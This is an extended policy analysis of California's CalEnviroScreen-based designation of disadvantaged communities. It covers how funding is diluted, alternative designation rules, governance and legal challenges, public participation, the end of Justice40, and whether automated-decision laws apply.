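| List | Tracts | Average per tract |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% by score | 2,259 | $111,000 |
| List adopted in 2026 | 2,704 | $92,000 |
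| Adopted list plus 10%, as with a third model | about 2,970 | $84,000 |
| Top 35% by score | about 3,160 | $79,000 |
| Top 40% by score | about 3,610 | $69,000 |

Replacing the adopted list with the top 35% would cut the average by about 14%. Carry-over and the small category of unscored tracts had already cut it by 17%, so CalEPA has accepted slightly more dilution than this before. The reduction would be a little larger if the state also kept the carried-over tracts that rank below the 35% cutoff.

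These averages can be misleading because the state funds individual projects instead of dividing the money equally. $250 million would pay for only about 17 affordable housing projects of average size, so most tracts would get none under any of these lists. A longer list mainly adds applicants for the same grants, which lowers a designated tract's chance of winning one.

The 25% is also a minimum, and agencies spend more than that. Brightline concludes that dilution is unlikely because 48% of the money goes to disadvantaged communities and more than 75% goes to all priority populations, for whom the legal minimum is 35%. At 48%, the average would be about $178,000 per tract on the adopted list and $152,000 on the top-35% list. Both are well above the figures in the table, but the average would still fall by 14% because the longer list divides the money among more tracts. These spending shares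 also come from years when the minimum was easy to exceed, which may not last if auction revenue falls as expected.

A longer list would also weaken the minimum, which the averages don't show, because money that the added tracts already receive would count towards it. Suppose the 900 added tracts already get $50 million a year, perhaps because many are low-income communities. Agencies could then cut spending in the original 2,259 tracts to $200 million, or $89,000 each, and still meet the $250 million minimum without giving the new tracts anything extra. The legislature could prevent this by raising the minimum in proportion to the list.

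### A route for places with bad data

CalEPA already has special categories for tribal lands and for heavily polluted tracts without an overall score. Several groups wanted a similar category for tracts whose scores are based on unreliable data. The California Environmental Justice Alliance proposed accepting local income surveys, which would address unreliable income data directly, but each survey would need funding.

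A more general rule could designate any tract whose margin of error reaches the cutoff. A tract at 72, give or take five points, would qualify, while one at 74, give or take half a point, would not. This would protect places the census counts badly, but it would also favor tracts with uncertain estimates, including small ones that aren't poor. The rule would work better for deciding where to collect better data than for designating tracts.

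San Mateo County suggests accepting the disadvantaged communities that cities and counties identify. A state law, Senate Bill 1000, requires local governments with such communities to identify them in their general plans, which guide land use. The county's own analysis uses census block groups, income limits adjusted for local costs, and local knowledge of flooding and sea-level rise. The county can therefore find a poor neighbourhood that would not show up in a tract's average.

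If local governments identified disadvantaged communities, they would be deciding who qualifies for state money. Each would gain by identifying as many communities as it could, and rich counties can afford more detailed studies. The state could limit how many communities each county may add, but it would then need a formula for the limits.

### Separate lists for separate purposes

The Upstream Evidence Project's *2026 DAC Designation* (2026) rejects the combined score as the sole basis for designation. Huynh directs the project, a group of scientists and policy experts, and signed the letter with Cassandra Chou and Allison Koenecke. They repeat Huynh's view that composite indicators are for exploration and not for making decisions, and quote a 1993 critique that said using such indices for decisions requires "an act of faith rather than informed judgment". They argue that the score doesn't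 measure any real quantity, that nobody can validate it, and that random error in the data can determine which tracts rank above the cutoff.

The project proposes designating places by individual indicators that match the purpose of the funding. Funding for clean water would go to places with contaminated water, and funding for waste cleanup to places near toxic sites. Its model is the federal checklist, which had separate categories of burden. In the wastewater category, a tract qualified if it was at or above the 90th percentile for underground storage tanks and releases or for wastewater discharge, and at or above the 65th for low income.

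State officials partly agree about what the score means. Amy Gilson of OEHHA told CalMatters that it ranks tracts and isn't "an absolute measure of environmental health burdens". But a ranking used to divide money still has to rank places by something that matters. High scores are linked to hospital stays, so the project's claim that nobody can validate the score is a little too strong. That link doesn't settle the project's main concern, though, which is the use of the score for designation.

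The letter also praises CalEPA for including tracts in the top 5% for pollution, as a step towards using individual measures. That category is much narrower than the letter implies, because CalEPA found that only nine tracts qualified.

A separate list for water could help San Miguel, where drinking water is contaminated, if the tract also passed the income test, but no list could help Chinatown with its indoor air until the state measures indoor air. Separate lists are also more vulnerable than an average to errors in any one indicator, and, like the federal checklist, they miss places with many moderate burdens.

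Together, the lists needn't cover more of the state than the present one does. If each of the 14 pollution indicators independently selected a tenth of tracts, 77% of tracts would be on at least one list. An income test that only 35% of tracts pass would reduce this to about 27%, though the true figure would differ because pollution and poverty are related. Each tract would get priority only for money that addressed its own problem.

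Separate lists make more work for applicants. The California Environmental Justice Alliance already complains that agencies' differing maps cause confusion and extra paperwork for the communities that need the money. It wants CalEPA to publish a table showing which programmes use the label and how.

The application form that Caltrans describes for the state's walking and cycling programme lets applicants show disadvantage by median income, CalEnviroScreen, free or reduced-price school meals, the Healthy Places Index or another measure. Applicants who use the school meals measure must show how the project benefits the school's students. A town like Oceano, where school records show far more hardship than the census, could therefore use the better evidence. This flexibility favours applicants with enough staff to work out which measure suits them best.

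### Does targeting the label reach the goal?

Changing the cutoff won't help much if the label identifies the wrong places for a programme's goal. Two studies tested the federal checklist against particular goals, one for air pollution and one for flooding.

Wang, Apte and colleagues (2023) modelled exposure to fine particles across the contiguous United States under three 20-year scenarios. The first continued historical trends in emissions. The second doubled the historical rate of reduction in federally designated tracts and the third quadrupled it, and both left the trend elsewhere unchanged. The researchers estimated exposure with a model of how pollution forms and travels, and assumed the population would not change.

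At the start, exposure was about 6% above the national average for people in designated tracts and 3% above it for people with low incomes. The racial gaps were larger, with exposure 20% above average for Black people, 14% above for Asian people, 10% above for Hispanic people and 7% below for White people.

Both faster scenarios eliminated the gaps for designated tracts and for people with low incomes. Everyone's air improved, and the racial gaps shrank in absolute terms, but the gap for the most exposed racial group grew relative to average exposure. For example, if average exposure falls from 7 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre and a group's exposure falls from 8.4 to 4.9, the gap shrinks from 1.4 to 0.9 but grows from 20% to 22.5% of the average.

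The checklist left out race, and the tracts it designated had only modestly higher shares of people of colour than the country as a whole. These tracts held about 34% of the population, so the federal goal of 40% of the benefits was only slightly more than their proportionate share. Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggested that both kinds of racial gap would shrink only if emissions fell faster in or upwind of communities of colour.

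Whether this counts as failure depends partly on whether the absolute or the relative gap in exposure matters more. People's lungs respond to the amount of pollution, so a smaller absolute gap is a real gain. Koolik, Bullard and colleagues (2025) defend the relative measure in *Eliminating air pollution disparities requires more than emission reduction*. The absolute gap is the relative gap multiplied by average exposure, so if a group's exposure stays 20% above average, the absolute gap disappears only when pollution does. They conclude that policy has to reduce the relative gap as well as emissions.

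The scenarios cover only one pollutant and assume aggressive cuts to it rather than the reductions that federal grants achieved. The result may not hold for California's index, in which places with more Latino and Black residents score higher on average.

In *Funding rules that promote equity in climate adaptation outcomes*, Pollack, Santamaria-Aguilar and colleagues (2025) studied federal grants for raising houses above flood level in Gloucester City, New Jersey. They combined detailed flood maps with estimates of each house's value and likely damage. They defined a household's risk burden as expected annual flood damage divided by the value of the house, then compared six ways of spending a limited budget.

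Three rules ranked individual houses by net benefit, initial risk burden, or how much raising the house would reduce that burden. The other three ranked houses by net benefit but required most of the benefits to go to areas designated by the federal checklist, a federal index of social vulnerability, or a test for low and moderate incomes.

The federal checklist did worst. It designated one of the city's tracts, which was at the 65th percentile for low income but only the 20th for flood risk. A neighbouring tract at the 70th percentile for flood risk was not designated because it was at the 59th for low income. Raising the few at-risk houses in the designated tract would have cost more than it saved. Because most of the benefits had to go to that tract, the rule blocked money for badly flooded houses elsewhere in the city.

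With $1 million to spend, ranking houses by net benefit meant raising the most valuable one, worth $443,000 with a risk burden of 19%. The most burdened house, worth $109,000 with a burden of 43%, got nothing. The expensive house ranked higher because its expected damage was about $84,000, compared with about $47,000 for the cheaper one. Under the rules that required most benefits to go to designated areas, the most burdened house got no funding until the budget was $2.5 million.

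For budgets from $1 million to $3 million, only the two rules based on risk burden reduced inequality in that burden between cheaper and more expensive houses. This is unsurprising, because the study judged the rules partly by the same measure that these two used to choose houses. But they also produced about as much overall benefit as the rules based on net benefit, so helping the most burdened households only slightly reduced the total.

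Gloucester City is small, and most of its households are in an area that counts as disadvantaged under at least one definition, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The measure also does not account for income. A well-off landlord may own a cheap house, and losing the same share of a house's value to damage can be harder for a poor owner to bear.

Ranking houses requires flood maps and property data that few small towns can produce. Pollack and colleagues suggest that federal agencies help provide them and, where that isn't possible, that applicants be allowed to choose their own way of setting priorities. New Jersey's definition of overburdened communities, for example, did better than the federal checklist on every objective, although it left out the most burdened house.

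## Who controls the tool and how it can be challenged

CalEPA could adopt most of these alternatives without asking the legislature. Senate Bill 535 leaves the method to the agency, and a later law exempts the agency's designations from the procedure that governs most state regulations. Residents of a neighbourhood left off the list therefore have to persuade the agency, get a new law passed or convince a court that the agency broke existing law.

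### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides | Main limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and Governor | Minimum shares of the fund, criteria for designation, yearly spending | State constitution |
| OEHHA | CalEnviroScreen's indicators, data and formula | Its own published criteria |
| CalEPA | Which places are disadvantaged communities | Criteria in the law, and at least one public workshop |
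| CARB | Spending targets and guidelines | Minimum shares of the fund |
| Agencies that award grants | How much the label counts in each programme | Their own laws and CARB's guidelines |

The powers are less separate than they appear in the table. OEHHA and CARB are both part of CalEPA, whose secretary the Governor appoints, and no outside body has to approve the formula or the list. An outside check would matter most if an official tried to adjust the index to benefit a political party, which the audit's manipulation test showed is possible.

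Nobody supervises all the uses of the label. In its response to comments on the draft, OEHHA writes that it can't always track how agencies use the tool, so it can't ensure that they use it appropriately. It has added basic guidelines to the technical report, promised fuller ones, and asked agencies to contact it before relying on the scores.

A city that loses a grant may not know which agency is responsible. The funder can point to CalEPA's map, CalEPA can say it drew the map for the climate fund, and OEHHA can say it never designed the tool to settle every funding decision. The table of uses that the California Environmental Justice Alliance has asked CalEPA to publish would help clarify this.

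### What the rulemaking exemption removes

Most California regulations must follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The act requires an agency to publish its proposal with reasons, take written comments for at least 45 days and answer the objections. The Office of Administrative Law, which is independent of the agency, then checks whether the regulation is necessary, clear and within the agency's powers. Senate Bill 862 of 2014 exempted the designation of disadvantaged communities from this process but required at least one public workshop, as CalEPA explains in its July proposal.

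CalEPA exceeded that minimum in 2026. It held two public workshops online and a third for tribes, and took comments until 14 August, about 45 days after it published the proposal. Escalon Times' *Communities Most Impacted by Pollution in Line for Assistance* (2026) gave an earlier deadline of 31 July, which would have allowed a month.

The exemption only slightly reduced the time the public had to comment. Its larger effect was to free CalEPA from the legal duty to answer each objection and to defend its reasoning to the Office of Administrative Law. Under the ordinary procedure, anyone could have pointed out that the hardship statistics behind the 25% cutoff don't add up to 25%, and the agency would have had to reply in writing.

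The full procedure can take a year, and the old list would stay in force in the meantime. That seems a good reason to exempt routine data updates, but a weaker one to exempt the cutoff, which hasn't changed since 2014 and which CalEPA could have put through the full procedure at any time since.

### Routes for a place that is left out

Only federally recognised tribes can have CalEPA consider a particular piece of land on evidence specific to that land. A tribe can request a consultation and submit documents showing that it controls the land, and the agency decides whether the documents give it a reasonable basis to agree that the tribe does. According to CalEPA, five tribes asked to add land to the 2022 map, and the land added through consultation stays on the 2026 map.

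The tribe has to prove control of the land, not pollution or poverty, so the decision is simpler than one about a tract in Chinatown would be. Still, it shows that CalEPA can combine a statewide formula with individual claims. Accepting local income surveys, as the Alliance wants, would extend this approach to other places.

Everyone else, including legislators, can report an error in the data or send a comment. Eleven members of the Bay Area Legislative Caucus signed an August letter asking CalEPA's secretary for four changes to the criteria. They complained that the region had raised concerns about every version of the index since 2014, and that its feedback "has not been meaningfully integrated". The final criteria include none of the four changes.

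Legislators can also change the law, but Assembly Bill 1600 shows that little of a proposed change may survive. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) reports the bill's author as saying it would expressly designate farmworker housing as disadvantaged, and records no opposition.

Before the final votes, legislators removed the permission to add farmworker communities and the duty to revise the screening tools. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires CalEPA to determine whether designation would bring farmworker communities more investment, whether statewide data are good enough to locate them, and what else keeps them from getting money. The agency must publish its findings and consider them when it next designates communities. The amended section sets no deadline and doesn't require the agency to designate any community.

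The result is disappointing for supporters, but the questions are sensible because the home-insulation programme they had in mind doesn't use the label.

A lawsuit would be harder to win. California courts generally treat this kind of decision as policy and overturn it only if it was arbitrary, lacked evidence or broke a required procedure. CalEPA would probably lose if it skipped the workshop or ignored one of the law's four kinds of criteria. But a resident of the tract at 74.52 would have to show that no reasonable agency could put the cutoff at 75, even though any cutoff leaves some tract just below it. No court appears to have overturned a designation.

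Assembly Bill 1600 may make it easier to sue CalEPA if it never publishes its findings on farmworkers. Because the law uses the word "shall", a court could order the agency to publish them, but not to decide in farmworkers' favor.

### What participation changed in 2026

Between 2024 and 2025, OEHHA worked with eight community organisations on the proposed updates for version 5.0 of the index, including the two new indicators, in a process it calls co-design. OEHHA (2026) admits that its earlier community engagement was limited beyond the workshops and written comments that came with each update, although it had kept in regular contact with academics and other state agencies.

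OEHHA then received more than 100 comments on the draft, in writing and at workshops. According to OEHHA's workshop summary (2026), participants asked how the agency had chosen the data and why some tracts' results had changed so much. The table shows the outcome of the main requests about the score and the designation.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct errors in the data | OEHHA corrected four indicators across the state |
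| Say what the tool is suitable for | OEHHA added basic guidelines and promised more |
| Add climate hazards | OEHHA will start evaluating the data in 2027 |
| Change the weights or structure | OEHHA judged this not feasible for version 5.0 |
| Widen the cutoff or add categories | CalEPA kept the categories it had proposed |

Some commenters who pointed out errors got them corrected, while those who wanted a different rule got a promise or nothing. This is partly reasonable, because an address is either right or wrong, whereas moving the cutoff takes priority away from someone. But it means that participation has had the most influence on the least political parts of the system.

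All eight partner groups named climate risk as a priority, but OEHHA replied that climate hazards don't fit CalEPA's definition of cumulative impacts, which covers pollution and the characteristics that make people more vulnerable to it. It gave a similar reason for leaving out tree cover. The tool therefore won't count flooding in the Canal unless officials widen the definition. OEHHA says it may do so, and may set up an advisory group like the one that helped design the original framework between 2008 and 2013.

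The groups that helped design the score did not help design the cutoff for designation, which ties the score to funding. American Community Media's *California Updates Pollution Mapping Tool to Identify Communities Most at Risk* names four of the eight partners, including the California Environmental Justice Alliance and Physicians for Social Responsibility Los Angeles. In August, after two years of work on the score, both signed a letter from the Alliance complaining that they had too little data to judge possible changes to the designation.

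The public workshops on the designation lasted 90 minutes each. The agenda in CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 DAC Designation Overview* (2026) allotted 50 minutes to small-group discussion, 15 to reporting back, and only 5 to explaining the new index.

CalEPA lists 41 numbered written comments on the designation. Judging by the names, at least 18 (44%) came from Bay Area organisations, governments or politicians, although the region has about 19% of the state's tracts. At least ten came from public bodies or elected officials, and only about seven from individuals. Some imbalance is natural because the Bay Area had the most to complain about, but the places that would have lost money under the Bay Area's proposals hardly appear. If the agency had decided by counting letters, it would have moved money towards the regions most able to submit them.

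Some groups wanted a longer list, but the Center on Race, Poverty & the Environment (2026) warned that the proposed changes could add communities that aren't otherwise disadvantaged, and asked for more data and time. That was probably the right response, given the evidence CalEPA had released.

### How California compares with the National Academies' advice

State officials say their model follows the recommendations of the National Academies, which advise American governments on science. The report OEHHA cites in its response to comments is about cumulative impact assessment in general, so the Academies' 2024 report on mapping tools, written for the White House, is a more direct test of that claim. Its opening recommendations cover community partnerships, documentation, validation, and a structured process for building an index, including an assessment of uncertainty.

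California does best on documentation. The National Academies named CalEnviroScreen as a tool whose published methods let users follow the reasoning behind it. They also doubted that people would ever fully agree on the best data or method, which supports OEHHA against critics who expect a formula that everyone accepts.

The state has improved its partnerships with communities but still falls short in places. The Academies advise agencies to be open about how they will use community input and to help people who feel badly represented take part, for example by paying them or providing childcare. OEHHA's response sorts the comments into 12 categories and answers each, which is more than many agencies do. However, a small town with a bad census estimate still has to write a technical letter, as Krieg did for Oceano and San Miguel, with no assurance that anyone will examine the town's figures.

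The Academies recommend several kinds of validation. Ground truthing compares the tool's data with what is actually in a place, convergent validation compares its results with those of similar tools, and community validation asks residents whether the results match their experience. California has done some of each. OEHHA's partners reviewed cancer estimates and advised against using them, and complaints about Bayview-Hunters Point led OEHHA to a waste generator missing from its data. But these checks depend on someone noticing a problem, and the Bay Area has more people looking for problems than most rural counties do.

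The handling of uncertainty is the weakest area. The Academies call for "robustness analysis of all major decisions" in choosing and combining indicators. The developers' own test was small, and outside researchers carried out the audit of version 4.0. OEHHA could run the same eight versions on the new data and publish how many of them would designate each tract. That would need no new surveys and wouldn't oblige CalEPA to change the list.

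The Academies pointed out that the federal tool's checklist gave more influence to categories with more indicators, because each extra indicator gave a tract another chance to qualify. But they praised the tool's documentation and public code.

### The end of Justice40

In Executive Order 14008, issued in January 2021, President Biden announced the Justice40 goal of directing 40% of the benefits of certain federal spending to disadvantaged communities. The order also called for the screening tool, but the first final version didn't appear until November 2022. In the meantime, agencies used their own definitions of a disadvantaged community. The Energy Department's definition used 36 indicators and selected 15,172 tracts (Mohankumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Principal Component Regression to Study the Impact of Economic Factors*).

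President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days the White House tool was offline, and in February the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed EJScreen, its own mapping tool. A coalition of researchers and non-profits called Public Environmental Data Partners published working copies of both. The White House tool was easy to restore because its code was already public.

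The copies preserve the maps for researchers, but they have no official status, so no agency has to prioritize a tract because a copy shows it as disadvantaged. The copies will also become outdated. Volunteers can update the census figures, but they can't easily replace federal pollution models if the government stops running them.

The administration cancelled grants as well. *Public Health Improvements Stall Amid Trump's DEI Crackdown* (Lumpkins, 2026) describes Thomasville, a small city in Georgia that had won $19.8 million from the EPA's Community Change Grants. The plan included turning an empty building in Dewey City, a historic Black neighbourhood, into a clinic. An ageing wastewater system has contaminated the creek beside the neighbourhood. Three months after winning the grant, Thomasville was one of 80 communities to lose their money.

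In June 2025 grant recipients brought a class action against the EPA, arguing that it had no power to shut down a programme that Congress had ordered and paid for. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the case that August. He held that the dispute was essentially about grant agreements and so belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money for a broken contract but generally can't order an agency to restart a programme. In April the Supreme Court had taken a similar view in a case about cancelled education grants. The EPA grant recipients appealed the dismissal.

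### What a statute protects

Justice40 was easier to end than California's label would be, largely because it rested on an executive order and the label rests on a statute. A president can revoke an order in a day, while a California governor would need the legislature to repeal Senate Bill 535. Opportunity Zones, which are in the federal tax code, became permanent in the same year that Justice40 ended.

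The EPA cancelled the Community Change Grants even though they rested on a statute. Congress created the programme in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and reserved it for disadvantaged communities, but left the definition to the EPA. In July 2025, Congress also took back any money the EPA hadn't yet committed. A tax credit is harder to stop in this way, since an investor who meets the conditions can claim it without waiting for an agency to pay out.

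California's law requires CalEPA to identify disadvantaged communities and sets the 25% minimum for them, but it doesn't mention CalEnviroScreen, the 75th percentile or carry-over. A new secretary could therefore replace the index, or cut the list to the top 10%, after a single workshop, as long as the new method still reflected the law's criteria. The legislature could prevent this by writing the tool into the statute, but it would then have to pass a bill to fix any faults in the tool.

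If auction revenue falls and programmes with a prior claim take most of it, communities can keep a legally secure designation but receive very little money.

### Why most tools leave out race

Under both California and New York law, an area can count as disadvantaged if it has a concentration of people with low incomes, high unemployment, high rent burdens or little education. New York's 2019 climate law also lists members of groups that have historically experienced discrimination because of their race or ethnicity. New York's index therefore includes race and ethnicity, while OEHHA dropped race from California's index early on for legal reasons.

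Race has a modest weight in New York, as one of the four parts of the population score in the formula that Daouda and Gould give. If a tract's average on the race and ethnicity indicators were 80 instead of 20, its population score would be 15 points higher, out of a maximum combined score of 200. That difference could change the designation of a tract near the cutoff, but it would not put a tract with little other disadvantage on the list.

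The main legal objection comes from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply their strictest test, under which the government must have a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a general history of discrimination wasn't enough to justify racial quotas in city contracts, and in 2023 it struck down race-conscious university admissions. A critic of New York's index could argue that a tract ranks higher, and its residents benefit more, partly because of their race. Biden officials left race out of the federal tool because they expected such a challenge.

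New York's defenders can reply that the index classifies places, not individuals, so a White resident of a designated tract gets the same bus line as a Black neighbour. In a 2007 case about school assignments, Justice Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that officials could consider neighbourhood demographics when drawing attendance zones or allocating resources, and that this was unlikely to trigger the strictest test. Defenders can also say that the indicator measures something real, since housing discrimination helped determine who lives beside the freeway.

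That reply is reasonable, but the 2023 ruling has made it riskier. Kennedy wrote only for himself and was discussing schools. No court appears to have ruled on New York's index.

In California, Proposition 209, which voters passed in 1996, also bans preferential treatment by race in public employment, education and contracting. A grant for a park isn't obviously any of these, so the ban may not apply to most climate spending, but an agency that hires contractors has reason to be careful. Public bodies in the state have taken different approaches to using race. The Bay Area's planning agencies, for example, use it in their own designation (MTC/ABAG).

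A formula that leaves out race can still produce results that correlate with it. Mohankumar and colleagues cite a study in which race and ethnicity helped to predict which tracts the federal government called disadvantaged. Opponents could challenge a race-neutral formula too, if they could show that officials chose it to reach a racial result. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected such an argument against a Virginia school's admissions policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. California's approach is therefore safer. It probably also gives up less than the federal tool did, because places with more Latino and Black residents already score higher on CalEnviroScreen.

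### Do laws on automated decisions apply?

Assembly Bill 302 of 2023 requires California's technology department to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. It defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or classification, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and datasets.

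CalEnviroScreen fits most of this. It uses data analysis to produce a score that guides a decision the law leaves to CalEPA's discretion. Its effect on people is often indirect, since the label applies to land, but a homeowner who can't get free solar panels because of their address is certainly affected. The data include a ranking that CalEPA uses to make the list, so the state could only argue weakly that the index is just a published dataset.

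The law's limit to "high-risk" systems is a bigger obstacle. The term covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and the law's examples are access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Neighbourhood grants aren't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive. The disadvantaged-community label does help decide where subsidised housing goes, though not who gets a flat. The index probably isn't high-risk, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. The state has read the law narrowly so far, and its first inventory, in 2025, listed no high-risk systems.

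Inclusion in the inventory would change little. The inventory must describe the decisions each system supports, the data the system uses, any research on how well it works compared with the alternatives, and the steps taken against bias and error. OEHHA already publishes much of this. The research on alternatives would be the useful addition, but the law requires agencies to report such research only if it exists. The law also gives nobody a right to appeal. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions don't help either, because they apply to businesses.

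Federal guidance covers even less. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for artificial intelligence in federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a state's index. It also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, which would leave out a checklist like the Justice40 tool even if a federal agency still used it. The machine-learning model behind CalEnviroScreen's fine-particle figures is closer to the kind of system the memorandum covers. But the strictest rules apply only where a model's output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and fine particles are one of 23 indicators.

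If a federal agency instead chose places for aid with a satellite model like Togo's, it would probably have to test the model beforehand, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that distributed the same money by a checklist would have none of these duties under the memorandum. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can recalculate a checklist and can't easily do that with a satellite model. But recalculating a score only shows whether the agency followed its own formula, and most of the people who wrote to CalEPA in August objected to the formula or the cutoff.
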